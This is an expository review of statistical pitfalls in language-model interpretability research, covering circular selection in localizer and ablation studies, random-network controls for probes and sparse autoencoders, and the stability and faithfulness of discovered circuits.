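Neuroscientists use localizers because the location of a region with a given function varies slightly between brains. To find a person's language network, they compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. Evidence from patients independently supports this localizer, because damage confined to the network impairs language but leaves arithmetic and reasoning about other people's minds largely intact.

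AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same kind of material on language models. They recorded each unit's activation on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and kept the units with the largest t-statistics. They then switched these units off in ten models and measured performance on three separate collections of language tests. As a control, they switched off the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and repeated the draw three times.

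Switching off 0.125% of the units had a large effect on performance (a standardized difference of 0.8), compared with 0.1 for random units. The researchers also gave models the words "The quick brown fox". In the examples they show, the models produced gibberish with the top 1% of units switched off, but nearly always finished the sentence correctly with random units switched off.

This result is not circular, because the selection and the tests used different texts and different measurements. Luck in the selection could not have produced it either, because units chosen by luck would in effect be random, and switching them off would do no more damage on new tests than the random control did.

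It is less clear that the units are specifically for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand its input, and so fails at every task posed in words. Removing units that the model needs for everything would have the same effect, and a comparison with random units can't distinguish the two cases. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* also objects to switching units off by setting them to zero. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so this can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which may cause some of the damage. If the localizer favours units whose activations are usually far from zero, zeroing random units will disturb the model less, making them too weak a control.

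The same team had less success locating units involved in reasoning about other minds. The localizer for this ability consists of ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or signs. Ten of each are enough to find the relevant network in a human brain, where nearby voxels tend to respond together and researchers know roughly where to look. Neither advantage applies to a language model. With ten texts per class, the standardized difference has a standard error of 0.45. One of the models has 131,072 units. Even if none of them responded to false beliefs, the 1,310 units in the top 1% would have an average standardized difference of about 1.2.

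AlKhamissi and colleagues found the expected drop in performance in only four of ten models for social reasoning, and in three of ten for a mathematical localizer that compared hard with easy arithmetic. They described these results as inconsistent, but their summary figure averages over only those four and three models and gives a p-value for each average. This appears circular, because the p-values describe the same ablation results that were used to select the models.

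*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* is a larger follow-up involving two members of the same team. It tested the same kinds of localizer on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with three test sets for each ability. Switching off the units the localizer ranked highest did not hurt performance significantly more than switching off 15 random sets of units or the units least active during the task. On one mathematics test, switching off the least active units hurt performance most. Switching off the units from the mathematical localizer also hurt social reasoning more than switching off those from the social localizer.

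The follow-up tested so few models that it could have missed a modest effect. It also scored the models' written answers, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which can detect smaller changes. But the follow-up does not support the idea that these two localizers find units specific to their tasks.

*On Emergent Social World Models* reaches a more favourable conclusion from 20 models. Switching off units chosen by theory-of-mind localizers lowered performance on pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The units were again selected and tested on different materials. However, the control was to switch off the least active units. If their activations are near zero, setting them to zero changes very little, so a larger drop for the selected units is almost guaranteed. Random units, or equally active units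 that respond to something else, would have been a stricter control.

### Neurons chosen for their effect on a task

A localizer selects units by their activations. Researchers can also select units by their estimated effect on the model's answers, which makes it even more important to test those units on data that wasn't used to select them.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons behind 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems with slightly different wording and different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers:

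score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

The score approximates how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation came from the other problem. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

Measuring the effect of those neurons on the same problems would be circular, because the score is already an estimate of that effect. Han and colleagues instead chose neurons using one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problems, and measured accuracy on a different task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks in six models. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't.

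This comparison is stronger than one with random units because the model also depends on the neurons from other domains. It addresses the objection that the selected units might be needed for everything, since damaging such units would have effects across domains.

The average of 25.9% depends heavily on one domain, though. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain, and it had the largest average drop, at 32.0%. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19%. Some of the formal tasks are also nearly the same, such as subtraction in digits and subtraction in words, so choosing neurons on one and testing them on the other is close to testing them on the data used to choose them. The contrast remains in the other domains, but it is much smaller for social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%) than for language (20.4% against less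 than 0.5%).

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. To check whether this alone produced the grouping, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and the rest, but not among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that shared vocabulary is not the whole explanation, although GPT-2 is also much weaker in other ways. Separate controls for prompt similarity supported the same conclusion.

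Kryvosheieva and colleagues used held-out sentence pairs to guard their grammar study against chance results. But the same automatic process generated all the pairs, so this test can't show whether the units respond to grammar or to how the sentences were built. The researchers therefore also selected units on other collections of sentences, some built differently, and found significant overlap with the original units. They also found no significant relationship between how consistently a point of grammar picked out the same units and how much harm switching those units off caused. Selecting the same units twice is evidence that the selection wasn't luck, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them.

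They then noticed that the overlap between different points of grammar was greatest for the three kinds of agreement, and looked at those more closely. A researcher who follows up the most striking part of a result risks following up noise. But they found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese, which is better evidence than a second test on the English sentences would have been.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a large effect from switching off neurons associated with parts of speech. The researchers identified 5,228 key neurons among 458,752 and collected 200 test samples for each grammatical category. Switching off the key neurons changed the part of speech of the model's predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. If the test samples weren't used to select the neurons, chance is unlikely to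 explain so large a gap. But the measure counts any change in part of speech, so it can't distinguish a model that can no longer handle nouns from one that is producing nonsense.

### How common is it in interpretability?

Nobody seems to have surveyed interpretability papers for circular analysis, as the 2009 survey did for fMRI papers, so we don't know how often researchers select and test on the same data. The closest work is a review by Nicolson and colleagues of computer vision papers that use concept activation vectors, several of them on medical images. They listed papers that would have benefited from further checks, including nine that could have tested whether the vector for one concept also captured another, but they did not look for reused data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is about evidence for circuits that does not hold up under defensible changes to the analysis, which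 is more like the problem in the study of 70 fMRI teams.

Most of the ablation studies described here tested units on data that had not been used to select them, but these studies do not represent the field well. They are recent, several share researchers, and most borrow their design from neuroscience, where separate localizer data were already standard. An audit of the field would need to sample papers without regard to their methods. It would also need a rule for when two sets of prompts count as separate data, since many test sets come from the same templates as the prompts used for selection.

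## Why do methods find structure in networks that have learned nothing?

The text fed to a network with random weights already has structure. Film reviews that contain "awful", for example, tend to be negative. If the random network turns "awful" into roughly the same numbers each time, a probe can learn to sort reviews by those numbers. The probe will also work on new reviews, because "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews there too. Testing on held-out data therefore guards against chance findings, but it doesn't show whether the network learned the structure or the structure was already in its input.

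Researchers check for this with a random-network control, in which they repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If the result is just as good, the original result is not evidence that the trained network learned anything relevant.

### Early controls

An early and well-known case came from image classifiers. A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced plausible maps. A map that traces the outline of a bird can look like an explanation even if the network has learned nothing, because the outline is already in the photograph and a simple edge-detection program can trace it without any neural network.

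*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes, too, recovered properties of language from randomized representations with surprisingly high accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) suggested changing the labels instead of the network. In their control tasks, each word gets one fixed random label, so "dog" might always belong to category 7. A probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word. If it does nearly as well on this task as on real parts of speech, it may be mostly memorising those too.

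### How a random network keeps information

Suppose a network gives every word a random list of 768 numbers, the size BERT uses, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Two lists can be compared by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is 1 for a list with itself, but for two different words it is typically only about 1/√768, or 0.036, above or below zero.

A probe can use the list for "great" minus the list for "awful" as its weights. Each "great" then scores about 1, each "awful" about −1, and any other word typically about 0.05 above or below zero. In a 20-word review that contains "great" once, the average score is about 0.05, with noise of about 0.011 from the other 19 words. The probe would nearly always classify the review as positive, even though the numbers for each word are random. Training a probe produces weights like these automatically, using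 many words at once.

Random layers on top need not destroy this information. If a layer multiplies the activations x by a square random matrix W, then W almost certainly has an inverse, and

v · x = (vW⁻¹) · (Wx)

A probe with weights v before the layer has an exact counterpart after it. Real layers also mix information between tokens and apply nonlinear steps, so linear probes gradually recover less of that information.

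### One trained network against a hundred random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean a complete analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a BERT with fully random weights that processed 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the researchers correlated the main directions of variation in the activations with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed p < 0.05. As in the salmon scan, the mistake was running many tests without correcting for their number, and the researchers expect that correction to remove these results. But a probe trained on the same random network also beat chance in cross-validation, and the number of tests does not explain that result.

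For such cases, the paper proposes a test against random networks. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on B random networks, including the training of a new probe for each. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

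If the trained network were no different from the B random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so its chance of landing in the top 5% would be at most 5%. With 100 random networks, three of which do at least as well as the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator counts the trained network itself.

The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but a small B limits how low the p-value can go. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks.

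The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks and tenfold cross-validation.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Random part of the control | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (1,000 sentences) | BERT | Whole network | None |
| Parts of speech (500 sentences) | BERT | Whole network | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All layers after the embeddings | Final layers |

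In the sentiment experiment, every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The gap between BERT and the random networks did tend to widen in the later layers. A study that compared BERT only with random guessing could have reported that BERT represents sentiment in every layer.

This doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Individual words reveal the sentiment of many reviews, so the random networks are a strong baseline. The sample was also small for detecting a modest advantage. In each round of cross-validation, the probe fitted 768 weights to 900 sentences, so it could easily learn noise unless the researchers regularized it. More sentences might have revealed a difference between the later layers and the random networks.

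A word's identity also reveals much about its part of speech. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner. The probes did best in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found, but their advantage over random networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the tokens and survives the random layers, so the useful quantity is how much the trained network adds.

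The third experiment revisits the finding by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) that probes could predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. The control kept the model's trained embeddings (the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before any layer runs) and randomized the layers that follow. The probes' score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that they predict.

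The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, because place names contain information about location. For example, a place whose name begins with "San" is more likely to be in California or Latin America than in Norway. Random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained layers kept it slightly higher than random layers did, and by the final layers the trained network's R² was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' average.

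A gap of 25 standard deviations is certainly not an accident, but it could still be small. All 100 random networks shared the same embeddings, so their scores probably varied little. If the standard deviation were 0.004, a gap of only 0.1 would be 25 standard deviations. The experiment supports the claim that Pythia's layers add something to the representation of space, but their contribution would have looked much larger in a comparison with random guessing. The random networks' embeddings were also trained, so the experiment separates what the layers learned from what the embeddings learned, rather than comparing Pythia with a network that has learned nothing.

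### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder has no such target, so one might expect it to find nothing sensible in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

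- the trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first step of training
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each feature from texts that activated it. A language model then received texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

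Trained and random models scored much closer to each other than to the noise control. The same was true on standard measures of SAE quality, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. The pattern held across model sizes and for the subset of SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

The noise control did poorly because it gave each occurrence of a word an unrelated input vector. In the other four versions, including the random networks, a word such as "papers" starts from the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it.

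The example features in the paper fit this account. Features from the random models were active on "papers", "tasks", "small" or "trainers". One, from the 20th layer of a completely random model, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description, about people or entities with authority or possessions, was wrong and made a simple feature sound abstract. The same thing can happen with trained models. A feature from the trained model's eighth layer was described as being about economic concepts, development and business, but in its three top examples it was active on the word "Development".

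One measure did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues recorded how a feature's activity was divided among different tokens in its strongest examples, and computed the entropy of that division:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity on token i. (Base 2 gives the result in bits.) A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent something more general than individual words. In the random models it tended to stay low.

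Features from the noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. It is informative when the feature also has a good description. In random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to predict its activity. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The average score doesn't distinguish these features from those for a single word, which can score just as well.

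The average score also depended little on the SAE itself. Heap and colleagues trained some very small SAEs on one Pythia model, with a dictionary only twice as large as the list of activations and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly less well, but their descriptions scored about the same.

The paper's first version suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version concludes, more cautiously, that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned computation, and it states that the result does not imply that SAEs fail on trained models. The later conclusion fits the evidence better, since the entropy measure showed a difference that the description scores did not. All the models came from one family, so the size of the effect may differ in other families.

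### Does the random network preserve structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why SAEs work on random networks. Both involve superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions because only a few are active at any time.

One explanation is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose the activations are x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the matrix D squeezes them into fewer dimensions. After multiplication by a random matrix W, the result is

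Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Each feature points in a new direction, but the list z hasn't changed, so the same few features are active and an SAE can still look for them.

The other explanation is that random layers make data look sparser. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data with 512 features, about five active at a time, in 256 dimensions, and compared them with normally distributed noise. They passed both through a small random network and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. The SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the artificial data than the noise on the inputs, but the difference was much smaller on the outputs. This suggests that a random network produces fairly sparse-looking activations whatever its input. Real word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

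There is some evidence for both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in full-sized transformers. If random layers only preserve structure, a feature from a random network at least reflects something in the text, but if they create structure, some features may reflect only the architecture.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

A second set of experiments leaves the language model alone and randomizes the SAE. An SAE has two parts. The encoder decides which features are active on a given token, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in which one part was random. In two versions, either the encoder's directions or the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed. In a third, "soft-frozen"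 version, the decoder's directions could move, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Fixed random decoder | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
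| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing facts through features | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for one SAE design and the others for another, at slightly different settings.)

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each decoder direction can therefore move far towards something useful and still count as close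 to random.

Its encoder was also trained. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the descriptions predict that activity, so a high description score for this version doesn't show that random features are interpretable. The random encoder is the better test of that, and it did clearly worse.

The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a text or its programming language, the researchers picked the one feature whose average activity differed most between examples with and without the concept. Fixed random decoder directions didn't lower the score, and random encoder directions lowered it by only 0.05. If the trained model's activations differ between positive and negative reviews, many random directions will pick up some of that difference, and the best of 73,728 can do quite well. It would keep working on new reviews, unlike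 the best noise feature in the search for anger, but that wouldn't show that the SAE had isolated sentiment.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could check whether SAEs found the right ones. When about 20 features were active at a time and all were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these designs found only three of the 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations add up to nearly the same activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations well using the wrong features.

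The fourth design, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the real features, so the failure isn't inevitable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality didn't show which design had found more of the real features.

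### Choosing what to randomize

All these comparisons are nulls, versions of the experiment without the thing the researcher claims to have found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, and the two SAE studies add others. The nulls leave different parts of the experiment intact, so a researcher can conclude different things when a method outperforms each one.

| Null | What it leaves intact | What beating it suggests |
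|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, or always choosing the commonest label | How often each label occurs | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link to the label isn't an accident of the sample |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons matter, not only the space they form together |
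| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training added something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The architecture, the text and the embeddings | The trained layers added something |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | That block added something |
| A partly trained version of the network | Whatever it had learned by then | Later training added something |
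| Random encoder or decoder in an SAE | The trained network | Learning that part of the SAE added something |

The same null can be useless for testing one method and informative for another. Rotating the activations doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and do equally well. But it does test a claim that single neurons have meanings, which should fail on rotated activations because each rotated "neuron" is a mixture of all the original ones. The BERT study that examined neuron 221 made much the same comparison, and found patterns in random directions as often as in single neurons.

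How researchers draw the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that random models with weights matched in scale to the trained ones resembled the trained model more than the model at initialization did. They suspect that training changes the size of the weights, and with it how activations grow from layer to layer. A measure might therefore separate the model at initialization from the trained one because of scale alone.

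Many of these nulls take little compute. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes one run of the model or less, and a researcher can make a random network without training it. SAEs are the exception because researchers must train a new one for each random network, which may be why the SAE studies compare only a few random versions.

### When the finding was already known

Rubinov objects that weak comparisons in network neuroscience, the study of the brain as a network of connected regions or neurons, let researchers present known facts as discoveries. He distinguishes strawman models, which leave those facts out, from benchmark models, which include everything important already known about the phenomenon.

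His example is a made-up property, "cosmicity", the degree to which a system resembles the universe. Brains have a lot of it, since neurons and galaxies both form nested networks of billions of interacting parts. Cosmicity would be highly significant when tested against a strawman model that lacks the known structure of neural circuits. A researcher might then propose that the brain works like the cosmos. But the known structure probably explains the resemblance already, so the analysis explains the same data twice. Researchers could keep "discovering" such properties indefinitely by testing each one against the same strawman.

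To avoid this, Rubinov would generate many artificial datasets that match the known facts but are otherwise as random as possible. He would then compute cosmicity in each and check whether the real brain has more. This is nearly the same as the Monte Carlo test with random networks. In the experiment on place names, the known fact is that embeddings already contain some geographic information. Random layers on top of trained embeddings are therefore a simple benchmark model, and random guessing is the strawman.

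A random network can be too weak a baseline. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on dishonest statements in a trained model and finds none in a random one. The random network has no way of relating "lie" to "mislead", so nearly any feature that reflects meaning would pass this test, including one for crime or for arguments. A model that represents the meanings of the words but not dishonesty would be a better baseline, but nobody knows how to build one. The researcher can still test the most likely alternative explanations, for example by checking whether the feature is active on honest statements about crime.

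Benchmark models are hard to build in neuroscience too. Rubinov notes that systems neuroscience has no benchmark model of vision, although researchers know many facts that such a model should include, such as the close balance between excitatory and inhibitory activity. He adds that tests against benchmark models can show that a feature adds to existing knowledge, but not, by themselves, that it causes anything.

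## Do interventions on the model protect against false findings?

Interventions protect against one kind of false finding, in which a researcher concludes that a network uses information it only contains. A probe can detect information that has no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, the researcher has to change how the information is represented inside the network and see whether the output changes.

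Activation patching is a common way to intervene on a model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

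If a researcher changes one component of a model and nothing else, only that change can explain a new answer. A correlation can't provide this evidence, because two things can vary together without either affecting the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) points out that the effect of one component on one pair of prompts is an exact number. Errors arise when researchers search for the largest effects or generalise from the prompts they happened to use.

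### Inflated effects

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge (a connection that carries one component's output to another) in GPT-2 small on each prompt in a dataset. An edge's effect varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its average.

An edge's average effect on 100 prompts is an estimate, so when a researcher ranks edges by that average, the ones at the top will look stronger than they are. The same happens with voxels selected by a contrast.

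Suppose the true average effects of the edges are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With n prompts, the formula that shrank brain correlations in the multilevel model gives the average share of a selected edge's measured effect that would remain on new prompts:

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²/n)

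This is 50% with 25 prompts, 80% with 100 and 98% with 1,000.

Selection hardly inflates the estimated effects of strong edges, as with strong voxels. If an edge's average effect is twice its standard deviation across prompts, the average over 100 prompts is 20 standard errors from zero. The bias therefore matters more for a list of 200 "important" edges than for the top five. Méloux and colleagues measured the variation between prompts but not the resulting inflation.

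### Testing published circuits

A search for a whole circuit has far more candidates than a search for single edges. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten edges out of 1,000. If each circuit's output were a random choice between two answers, more than 200 million circuits would match the full model on all of 50 prompts. Real circuits don't behave like independent coin tosses, and no search tests them all, but a search still moves towards circuits that score well on its prompts, including those that do so by chance.

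The usual score is faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output when the researcher replaces all activations outside it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
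- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. They used a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two were synthetic circuits in models compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John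 went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

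The two circuits that failed every test, greater-than and indirect-object, are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no fault, and a test with too little data would detect no fault in any circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

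They also compared the four discovered circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary collections of parts. But the random circuits were not chosen by a search, so a circuit tested on the prompts used to find it should beat them even if much of its score comes from fitting those prompts.

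Knocking out a circuit was a poor test on its own. When activations were replaced with those from an altered prompt, knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when the activations were set to zero.

### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

Computing exact effects takes two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt, so researchers usually approximate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing an activation as

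(activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original) × sensitivity of the output to that activation

The neuron score in the study of 46 tasks had the same form. It assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which fails when the output levels off. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the output is flat at 2, so the sensitivity there is 0 and EAP estimates no effect.

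EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the sensitivity over several points between the original and the altered prompt. In the example, the sensitivity is 0 over half of that path and 1 over the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. Researchers average these estimates over a set of prompts and build the circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

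Méloux and colleagues found that EAP's estimates varied between prompts even more than the exact effects did, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. They then tested how much the circuits themselves varied, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters on indirect-object, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. In the main test, they created 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each one.

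They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.79 means about 88%. The circuit error in the table is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
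|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is at least 0.8, and the average is well below that. The ranking of the rows is odd, because a new dataset should differ from the original at least as much as a resampled one does. The three averages may therefore not be strictly comparable. For example, the paraphrasing test left out the agreement task.

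Changes to the settings had larger effects. For the greater-than task in one Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. Judging by their sizes and Jaccard index of 0.086, the two circuits shared only three edges, yet their errors were 19% and 20%. When the altered prompt was made by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the amount of noise also changed which edges looked important.

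Some of this instability may come from poor circuits. In the same Llama model, the circuits for the other two tasks gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Bad circuits can easily differ from each other, so we can't infer from their differences whether good circuits would also differ.

### Faithfulness can prefer the worse circuit

Testing a circuit on held-out prompts shows whether it merely fitted the search prompts, but not whether faithfulness is the right thing to measure. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts for discovery, validation and testing. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and counted how often the one with the higher faithfulness score on the validation prompts did worse on the test prompts. A circuit did worse if it agreed less often with the full model's answers or, on the greater-than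 task, if it completed the sentence with a later year less often.

Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs. Some reversals are unavoidable, since each set had only 100 prompts and two circuits can be nearly equal. But sampling error can't explain the results when the researchers changed the values that replaced the missing activations. Among greater-than circuits they had made by swapping edges, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In those 53.4%, the higher-scoring circuit gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

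Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs unlike those in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it handles these unusual inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 pairs that faithfulness had persistently misranked, 96 of the rankings reversed. But their own measure of which circuit is better has the same weakness, because it also relies on replacement activations, which in this case always come from other prompts.

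### When two pathways each suffice

More prompts and better estimates can't help us choose between explanations that all fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The output always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

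If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so the circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. The circuit with only B and the circuit with both are also perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no reasonable preference can break the tie because the two are interchangeable.

Changing one component at a time does separate the explanations. The table shows the output of the full network and of each circuit. Changing a component outside a circuit does not affect that circuit.

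| Intervention | Full network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both components matches the full network in every row. Adding a new kind of intervention can rule out explanations that previously fit perfectly, but it can never make another explanation fit perfectly.

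The example also shows how ablation can miss a cause. Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in language models, where other components can compensate for an ablated one, so that the behaviour barely changes. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the hydra effect.

We can see which interventions will distinguish between the explanations when a network has only two components. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only on certain prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates a component's measured effect, which is well defined, from the claim that the model carries out the task in that component.

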